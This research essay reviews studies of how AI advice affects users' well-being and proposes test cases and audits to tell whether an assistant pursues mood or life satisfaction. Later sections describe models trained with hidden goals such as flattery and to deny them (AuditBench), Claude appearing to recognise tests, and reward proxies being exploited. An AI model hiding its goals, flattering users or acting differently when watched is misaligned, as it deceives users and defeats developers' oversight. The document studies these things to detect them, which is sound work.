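None of this would matter much if people ignored what assistants told them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues studied whether people follow such advice. The researchers work mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. They had 2,302 British adults each talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. About 95% of all participants answered questions again two to three weeks later.

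By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, who had received advice about hobbies. Among participants who reported a topic, people followed health advice most often (73.0%) and career advice least often (64.8%). They were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as advice about trivial matters. An assistant that told people like Dolan's friend to resign might well persuade many of them, though nobody checked whether participants had done what they reported.

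The advice had no lasting advantage over chatting about hobbies. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored about 0.09 standard deviations lower on well-being than the control group, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about the problem. At the follow-up, the difference was only −0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04. People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. The reason may be that people who are ready to change something both follow advice and feel better for other reasons.

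Giving the assistant personal details about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. It also raised well-being at the follow-up slightly, by 0.05 standard deviations, but personalised advice still did no better than the hobby chat.

The trial can't show that AI advice is useless, because everyone talked to an AI. Both kinds of conversation could have helped, or neither. The second survey also came soon for career advice, since someone who had decided to resign might still have been working out her notice when it arrived.

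A further limitation, more important here, is that Luettgau and colleagues combined the answers to ten questionnaires into a single score, which could hide a rise in mood and a fall in life satisfaction. The questionnaires included the Office for National Statistics' questions, which normally cover life satisfaction and whether life feels worthwhile as well as yesterday's feelings. Analyzing the answers separately could show whether mood rose while life satisfaction fell, without the need for a new trial.

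### Heavy use and companions

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies together in March 2025. The first, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They were randomly assigned to use text, a neutral AI voice or an expressive one, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal subjects or whatever they liked.

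People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after accounting for how they had started. But participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose friends moved away during the study, for example, would have had both more reason to feel lonely and more time for ChatGPT. The randomised comparisons gave small and mixed results. With equal time spent, voice users were slightly less lonely than people who typed, and people assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than people who chose their own. Average loneliness and socialising both fell over the month, but without a group that used no AI, Fang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the chatbot contributed to either change.

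The second study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), examined ordinary use. OpenAI's summary of both studies, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reports that programs searched nearly 40 million interactions for signs of emotional engagement and found none in the vast majority. Among heavy users of voice conversation, a small group accounted for most of the emotional use, and its members were more likely to call ChatGPT a friend. According to the summary, averages over all users may hide effects on such a group, just as they would hide harm to people like Dolan's friend.

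This kind of use is much more common on services built for companionship. For *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their chats. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026. People with fewer friends and relatives to turn to were more likely to use the service mainly for companionship, and people who used it that way had lower well-being. The researchers surveyed people only once, so the results can't show whether AI companions make people unhappy or unhappy people look for AI companions.

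*Living with AI Companions*, the follow-up about a year later, is better evidence than a single survey because it makes the order of events clearer. People who had talked to the chatbots intensively at first were more likely to use them for companionship and confide in them later, and this continued engagement was associated with lower well-being. Less contact with other people may explain part of the link. But a third factor, such as a worsening illness, could still lead people to use companions and also make them unhappier. Both studies are therefore better evidence of who uses companions than of how companions affect them.

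### Two weeks without AI

The best way to test whether using AI affects people is to take it away from some of them at random. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026), 625 American ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants, 306 of them for two weeks and 319 for one day. As in the Facebook experiment, the short break meant that both groups went through a similar process. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers could see whether participants had messaged ChatGPT from another device. Most participants used AI mainly to get things done, and about a fifth said they had never used it socially.

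Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group without AI. That group also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Some said they asked relatives for recipes, or colleagues for ideas, when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. This suggests that using an assistant can reduce contact with other people. Ratings of its answers wouldn't show that loss, because even an excellent recipe can replace a phone call to the user's mother.

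Neither emotional state nor a broader measure of well-being changed significantly. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness had grown to 0.16. The group that had gone without AI now also felt more competent and more autonomous, by 0.18 standard deviations each, though neither difference had been significant when the break ended. Members of that group said they were still using AI less, but the usage records that some of them shared didn't clearly confirm it.

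Eudaimonic scores rose when people did without AI, while their feelings stayed much the same. If this result holds up, it is the clearest case so far of AI use affecting one kind of well-being measure and not another. A developer who checked only users' moods would have missed the change, and so would one who stopped measuring when the experiment ended. But the estimate for emotional state at the same follow-up was 0.08 in the same direction, and the difference between that and the eudaimonic estimate of 0.18 could easily be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues planned the study to detect effects of 0.3 or more, so it provides little evidence about smaller ones.

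Dropout is another concern. At the end of the break, 86% of the two-week group answered the survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. If people who dropped out were 0.20 standard deviations worse off than those who stayed, as in the earlier study of life satisfaction, this imbalance could distort a simple comparison of averages by about 0.02 standard deviations. Zhao and colleagues compared people with their own starting scores, which should remove much of that distortion, and other methods of adjusting for dropout gave similar results. Participants also knew whether they had given up AI, and some may have expected to feel more connected. Only people who would accept $40 a week to stop using AI could take part, so the study probably missed those who value AI most.

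### Six months of Claude users

*Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, covers a longer period. Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September. It asked about life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships, and matched the answers with records of how people had used Claude (Faisal, *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, 2026). In March, just under 70% said that life was going well or very well, about the same share as in the general public.

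Over the six months, average capability, or people's confidence in their own skills, fell from 4.21 to 4.12. The other three measures did not change significantly. *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that agreement fell most for the statement about building new skills and knowledge. It dropped by 0.27 among people aged 18 to 24, three times the average, and rose slightly among people over 55. In interviews, 25% of the youngest group said AI had weakened one of their skills, compared with 7% of people aged 45 or over.

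This pattern resembles the effect of an AI that leaves people as satisfied as before while their competence declines, but it isn't evidence that Claude caused the decline, because everyone in the study used Claude and there was no comparison group. Even without AI, young people might have felt less capable in September because they had left university or failed to find a job. Only 28% of the original participants answered twice, and those who did may have changed differently from those who didn't. Some people may also have lost no skill but rated themselves lower because they had begun to compare themselves with increasingly capable AI systems.

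凤凰网 points out that the fall was unrelated to how much people used Claude, and that people who used it more over the six months felt slightly more capable. It concludes that AI shouldn't be blamed, but these findings don't rule out harm. People choose how much to use an assistant, and those who are learning a lot may use it more, which could hide a harmful effect. Light users might also have lost as much as heavy users if the effect depends on which tasks people hand over rather than how many.

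How people used Claude predicted their well-being better than how much they used it. 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), another Chinese report, says that people who used AI deliberately, rather than out of habit, scored higher on all four measures. The correlation was strongest for self-knowledge, at 0.36. Here too, people who know themselves well may just be more deliberate about everything they do.

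It was still useful to ask about more than one kind of well-being. If Anthropic had asked only about life satisfaction, it would have seen no change and had no reason to look further. To learn whether Claude was responsible, Anthropic would need a randomised trial lasting months.

### Which measures the studies included

Three of the studies below combined different kinds of measure into a broader score, and a fourth partly did so. None of the randomised trials followed people for more than about a month after it began.

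| Study | Feelings | Life evaluation | Purpose, growth or competence | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | No | No | No, only willingness to repair a conflict | Straight after one conversation |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Yes | Only satisfaction with social interactions | Only feeling understood by other people | End of three weeks |
| Kirk and colleagues | Yes | No | Only social connections | End of four weeks |
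| Luettgau and colleagues | Yes, in a combined score | Yes, in a combined score | Yes, in a combined score | Two to three weeks after one conversation |
| Fang and colleagues | Only loneliness | No | Only socialising and dependence on AI | End of four weeks |
| Phang and colleagues | Emotional cues in chats | No | No | No follow-up of well-being |
| Zhang and colleagues | Overall well-being score | Overall well-being score | Overall well-being score | Single survey |
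| *Living with AI Companions* | Yes, in a combined inventory | Yes, in a combined inventory | Yes, in a combined inventory | About a year |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | Only within a broader scale | Yes, competence and autonomy | Two weeks after a two-week break |
| Anthropic | No | Yes | Yes, capability and self-knowledge | Six months |

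## Test cases and audits that could separate the measures during development

Trials with real users take weeks or months, and they can't easily show which measure an assistant is pursuing. Developers can learn about this much sooner from the assistant's choices, though most choices don't distinguish between measures. For example, an assistant that pursues mood and one that pursues life satisfaction would both tell someone with chest pain to see a doctor. Developers need separating test cases, which are choices where the proxy measure and the target measure favour different options, such as the decision facing Dolan's friend.

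### Four test cases

Suppose a user is offered the same work at a higher salary, but with an extra 45 minutes of travel each way. An AI that pursued mood would probably advise against it, because people find commuting unpleasant and extra income does little for their feelings. An AI that pursued life satisfaction would be more likely to recommend it, because income is more strongly linked to how people judge their lives, but the income surveys don't show how much of that gain a longer commute would cancel. Testers could vary the salary and the travel time, and record where the AI changes its advice. For the same raise, an AI that pursued life satisfaction should accept a longer commute than one that pursued mood.

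Testers could check whether an AI is pursuing a eudaimonic measure by asking it to advise a couple who can't decide whether to have a child. Parents find more meaning in life than childless people do, but they have more stress and are about equally satisfied with their lives. A good assistant wouldn't tell the couple what to do, whichever measure it pursued, so testers would have to look at what it emphasizes, such as sleepless nights or a sense of purpose, and what it leaves out.

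When a user describes a quarrel in which she was clearly in the wrong, an assistant can offer honest criticism or comfort. Comfort is better for her mood, as the three-week trial of flattering assistants found. Criticism is probably better for her relationships, because flattered people are less willing to make amends. The evidence on life satisfaction is indirect, since the trial measured people's satisfaction with their social interactions, not with their lives. An assistant pursuing the user's approval would also offer comfort, so this case can't distinguish it from one pursuing her good mood. Testers could add a version in which the user asks for the harsh truth and says anything else will annoy her. An assistant pursuing approval would then criticise her, while one pursuing her mood might still comfort her.

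Finally, a user might be choosing between a hard evening course in statistics and free evenings. Ryff's personal growth scale has items about learning and change, so taking the course should lead to a higher score, while free evenings would be better for mood if the coursework is frustrating. This is the weakest of the four cases, because the prediction about growth is based mainly on the wording of the questionnaire, and the surveys compare people with and without degrees rather than people who are and aren't currently studying.

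| Choice | Hedonic measure | Evaluative measure | Eudaimonic measure | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better-paid job, longer commute | Decline | Probably accept | Little difference, if the work is the same | Fairly strong for feelings, moderate for life satisfaction |
| Having a child | Slightly against | Little difference on average | In favour | Moderate |
| Criticism or comfort | Comfort | Probably criticism | Criticism | Fairly strong for immediate mood, weaker for the rest |
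| Hard course or free evenings | Free evenings | Unclear | The course | Weak |

The commute separates mood from life satisfaction, and the decision about a child separates meaning from both, but no single choice separates all three measures. An AI's advice on several such choices would therefore be much more informative than its advice on one.

Developers can rely less on uncertain evidence by stating the outcomes in the test. They could tell the assistant that people who took jobs like this one were less cheerful a year later but more satisfied with their lives. Its advice would then depend less on its beliefs about commuting and more on which outcome it favours. But real users rarely have this information, so the assistant might treat these test cases differently from ordinary ones.

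Tests like these need few conversations. Suppose an AI that pursued life satisfaction would recommend the better-paid job in 70% of varied test conversations, and one that pursued mood would do so in 40%. About 20 conversations would give developers an 80% chance of telling the two apart. A trial that measured users' outcomes might need 7,400 users in each group. Developers wouldn't know these percentages in advance, but they could estimate them by instructing the same model to give whatever advice would most improve the user's mood, then whatever would most improve her life satisfaction. If the model's ordinary advice closely matched the advice it gave when told to improve mood, they would have reason to investigate.

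### Why ordinary tests miss the difference

An experiment with a video game shows how an AI can pass every ordinary test while pursuing the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The agent earned a reward only for collecting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, because it had learned to go right.

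The reward contained no mistake, so this was goal misgeneralization. A program generated each training level with different obstacles, so the agent learned to handle new ones. But no amount of this variety could have taught it the difference between going right and seeking the coin. Similarly, developers could test an assistant on questions from people of every age and occupation and still not learn which measure it pursues, if the same answer is always best for both mood and life satisfaction.

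Even when a test separates the goals, developers can mistake incidental success for pursuit of the right one. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up experiment, the agent got the coin in 59% of levels, but a simple program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.5%, because the coin was often in its path. The small difference may have come from the agent's skill at avoiding lava and monsters. An assistant that pursued mood would likewise often give the best advice for life satisfaction, so developers should compare the score of the assistant they are testing with that of an AI they have told to pursue mood.

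Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in a random place in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agent much more likely to seek the coin, and doing it more often helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. Results were less encouraging in a maze game, where an agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner went there even when the cheese was elsewhere. It kept relying on the location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region in training.

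Developers who rewarded life satisfaction would probably need more users like Dolan's friend in their training data than the 2% result suggests. The reward for a coin is exact and immediate, whereas a life satisfaction rating may come months later and mostly reflects other things in the user's life. If bad advice lowered such users' life satisfaction by half a standard deviation, developers would need about 126 of them just to establish which advice was better. If 2% of users were like this, developers would have to follow about 6,300 people to include that many.

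Langosco and colleagues expect AI systems to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that provide more frequent reward. Mood seems likely to fit both descriptions, because signs of it appear in almost every message a user writes. In another of their games, the agent earned a reward for opening chests and needed a key for each one. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. Similarly, if an assistant trained mostly with unhappy users, and cheering them up was usually the first step towards a more satisfying life, it might keep trying to cheer up people whose mood was already fine.

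### Finding choices on which possible goals disagree

Developers can't write a separating test case for a proxy they haven't thought of, but they may be able to find one automatically. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. The program could learn to recognize either the animals or the backgrounds, since both rules fit the photographs perfectly. Ordinary training produces only one rule, usually the one based on the most obvious features.

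Their method trains a network with several outputs, each of which has to classify the training photographs correctly. The network also sees a second set of photographs without labels, and training pushes the outputs' answers on these to be statistically independent. Requiring opposite answers wouldn't work, because an output that always contradicted the animal rule would still depend on the animals. One output may then learn the animal rule and another the background rule. The developers look at the photographs on which the outputs disagree most, such as a cow in a desert, and label a few of them to choose between the rules. In experiments where a misleading feature fitted the training labels perfectly, the method did better with 4 labels than two alternatives did with 128.

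For a well-being assistant, developers could train several models to predict which advice is good from the same follow-up ratings, while pushing them to disagree about a large collection of unrated conversations. The conversations with the most disagreement might include test cases that separate the intended measure from a proxy nobody had considered. Labeling these conversations would take much longer than labeling a picture of a cow, because it may take a year to learn which advice was best for someone's life satisfaction. The collection would also have to include people like Dolan's friend, or the models couldn't disagree about them. Lee and colleagues tested their method on classifying images and text, so it may work less well for an AI that gives advice or takes actions.

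### Audits for hidden goals

Auditors can also investigate a model without knowing what they are looking for. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, four teams examined a language model with a hidden goal, and three of them detected it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of exercise in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a bias towards Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts when the agent used only ordinary conversation, and in 58% when it used the best tool, which had another model write many varied texts for the target model to continue.

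The agent's success depended heavily on the model's behaviour. It reliably found models that flattered users or tried to form emotional bonds with them, because they did so in ordinary replies. It rarely found a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. A tool that made the model write the user's messages largely solved this problem, because many of the imaginary users claimed to work for Anthropic. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it were easier to catch than models that had learned from examples. Among those that had learned from examples and had the stronger training against confessing, the agent's average success rate was 22%, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

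An assistant that pursued mood would probably be hard to catch this way, since most of its advice would look good and it would have learned from rewards, not from a description of its goal. But nobody would have trained it to hide the goal. Developers who suspected it would also have an advantage over the agent because, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out, testing an explanation is easier than coming up with one. The agent sometimes had the right evidence but didn't produce the right explanation. For example, it read summaries of a model that became more enthusiastic as conversations went on, and misidentified this as flattery.

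*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a newer method, which uncovered the hidden behaviour in all seven AuditBench models on which the researchers demonstrated it. They chose these seven from 13 candidates after checking that each showed its behaviour in more than half of its replies to prompts designed to trigger it, and much more often than an ordinary model did. An assistant that pursued mood might also pass this check, but only if its developers already had the separating test cases to use as prompts.

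### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers can also look for a model's goal in its activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a way to describe activations in words. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which encourages informative descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the descriptions can include things the model has inferred about a user, such as their occupation.

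Anthropic tried the method on a model with a single hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Without access to the data that had instilled the motivation, auditors who had the descriptions identified it in 12% to 15% of attempts, while auditors with other tools succeeded in less than 3%. The descriptions can be wrong, and some mention phrases that never appeared in the conversation, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and checks them by other methods. Developers of a well-being assistant could check whether descriptions of its activity just before it gave advice repeatedly mentioned how the user would feel that evening. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe another tool developers could try, which reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its processing.

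In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) argues that developers need monitors that inspect activations directly more urgently as models' outputs and written reasoning reveal less. He reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change in 2025, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

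It would help if models represented the three kinds of well-being separately, but no study seems to have shown that they do. *Don't Ask* (2026) measured "wellbeing" inside small Llama models, but defined it by contrasting a sad tone with a happy one, so it covers only feelings. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) tested whether models could predict the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries, which covers only the evaluative kind. *Two Americas of Well-Being* (2025) comes closest. It fine-tuned language models to label social media posts separately for happiness and life satisfaction, so a post could be labeled high on one and low on the other. This shows that models can learn to label the two separately, but not that an ordinary assistant represents them separately inside.

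To test whether the assistant represents mood and life satisfaction separately, researchers could build one detector from texts that differ only in the writer's mood and another from texts that differ only in life satisfaction, then check whether the two disagree about someone like Dolan's friend. A detector built from ordinary happy and sad texts could track either quality, because cheerful writers usually sound satisfied as well. The reward in CoinRun was similarly consistent with both reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end of the level. Even with separate representations, the assistant might represent both measures but pursue only one, so researchers would also have to strengthen or weaken each representation and see which change altered the advice.

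### Benchmarks of human flourishing

Some tests already score AI models on how well they support human well-being. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 language models on 1,229 questions, some with correct answers and others asking for advice in realistic situations. Language models acting as expert judges scored the advice on seven dimensions, including relationships, health, meaning and faith. The best overall score was 72 out of 100.

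This benchmark can't separate mood from life satisfaction, because it puts them in the same dimension. Its overall score is a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven results across dimensions but not within one. If the happiness dimension were a simple average of mood and life satisfaction, an assistant that scored 90 for mood and 50 for life satisfaction would get 70, the same as an assistant that scored 70 for both. If they were separate dimensions, the geometric mean of the two scores would be 67 for the first assistant and 70 for the second. Meaning has its own dimension, so the benchmark could in principle detect an assistant that neglected purpose in favour of feelings.

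The models' poor scores on meaning aren't good evidence that they pursue feelings instead. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026), which describes a successor to the benchmark, notes that models scored higher on practical subjects such as finance and health than on questions about values, and that the original test used only single exchanges. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) instead has a simulated user respond over several turns, which might expose an assistant that steers people gradually.

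All of these benchmarks score what an AI writes, not what happens to the people who read it. Readers' ratings don't measure those effects either. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) found that people rated AI advice about self-discipline above advice from other people on all six qualities studied, even without knowing which was which, but it still called for tests of longer conversations and long-term safety.

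*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) proposes combining people's own reports with other evidence about their lives, and adding safeguards so that gains on one dimension can't hide serious losses on another. An AI that improved moods by making people less satisfied would then fail, provided mood and satisfaction counted as separate dimensions. The researchers say their framework isn't ready to be used as a reward for training AI.

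### Training on delayed outcomes

Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer at least one optional mode that aims at long-term well-being. Users who chose it could agree to answer questions days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would use the answers first to evaluate the model and later, where the answers proved valid, to train it.

One of their examples is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about somebody's ambiguous romantic signals. It is harmless to tell her once that the other person is probably busy. Repeating that reply over several weeks could stop her from being honest with herself, although each reply would look fine to a rater.

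They describe three kinds of training signal that could capture this, listed here from least to most resource-intensive. The first scores a single reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as encouraging the user to consider another person's perspective. The second uses a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out. The third directly compares whole series of conversations by their actual outcomes, such as how much regret users felt. The first two are themselves proxies, so an AI might learn to exploit them. Actual outcomes are closer to what developers want, but data on them is scarce and slow to arrive.

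Critics might object that follow-ups would be noisy and intrusive, and that an assistant that challenges people for their own good would be paternalistic. Anderson and colleagues reply that companies already optimize for engagement, which can also affect people's lives without anyone checking the results. They would collect as little data as possible and let users choose between an assistant that carries out requests and a coach that challenges them. Users could overrule the coach at any time, though Anderson and colleagues concede that default settings and labels could still steer people.

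Delayed follow-ups would help developers who want an AI to improve users' life satisfaction but currently reward it for mood or approval. Follow-ups wouldn't necessarily prevent goal misgeneralization, which can happen even when the reward is right. To make it less likely, developers would need follow-ups from users for whom the best advice for mood differs from the best advice for life satisfaction. They would also have to decide which measure to reward. Anderson and colleagues suggest the Satisfaction with Life Scale and a PERMA questionnaire, which together cover all three kinds of well-being, but they don't say how much each should count.

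### Advice, actions and recognized tests

An assistant's advice may not match its actions. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) compared the preferences that language models stated with the choices they made in a virtual environment. The correlation was stronger in some models and conditions than in others. The study concerned the models' own possible welfare, but a similar gap could affect how they treat users. An assistant might recommend the statistics course when asked, but keep postponing study sessions in the user's calendar to make room for pleasant evenings. Developers should therefore test how an assistant manages a calendar as well as what it recommends.

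A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Anthropic found signs that Claude suspected a test on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark. It found such signs 16% of the time in a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, although Claude never mentioned any suspicion in that test. It found them in under 1% of real conversations. These suspicions don't prove that Claude changed its behaviour, but an assistant that recognized a test of well-being advice could give the answer its developers hoped to see. Test cases that state the outcomes are probably the easiest to recognize. Real users' questions, used with their permission, should be harder to tell from normal use.

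Even if an assistant behaves normally in a test case, the test rules out only the proxies that would have led to different behavior from the target. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin and learned that the agent wasn't seeking it, but they needed further experiments to conclude that the agent was heading right rather than towards the wall at the end of the level. Similarly, an assistant that gave the best advice for life satisfaction on jobs, children, criticism and study might still be trying to get people to give high answers to the life satisfaction question. Nobody would see a difference until it found a way to raise people's answers without improving their lives.
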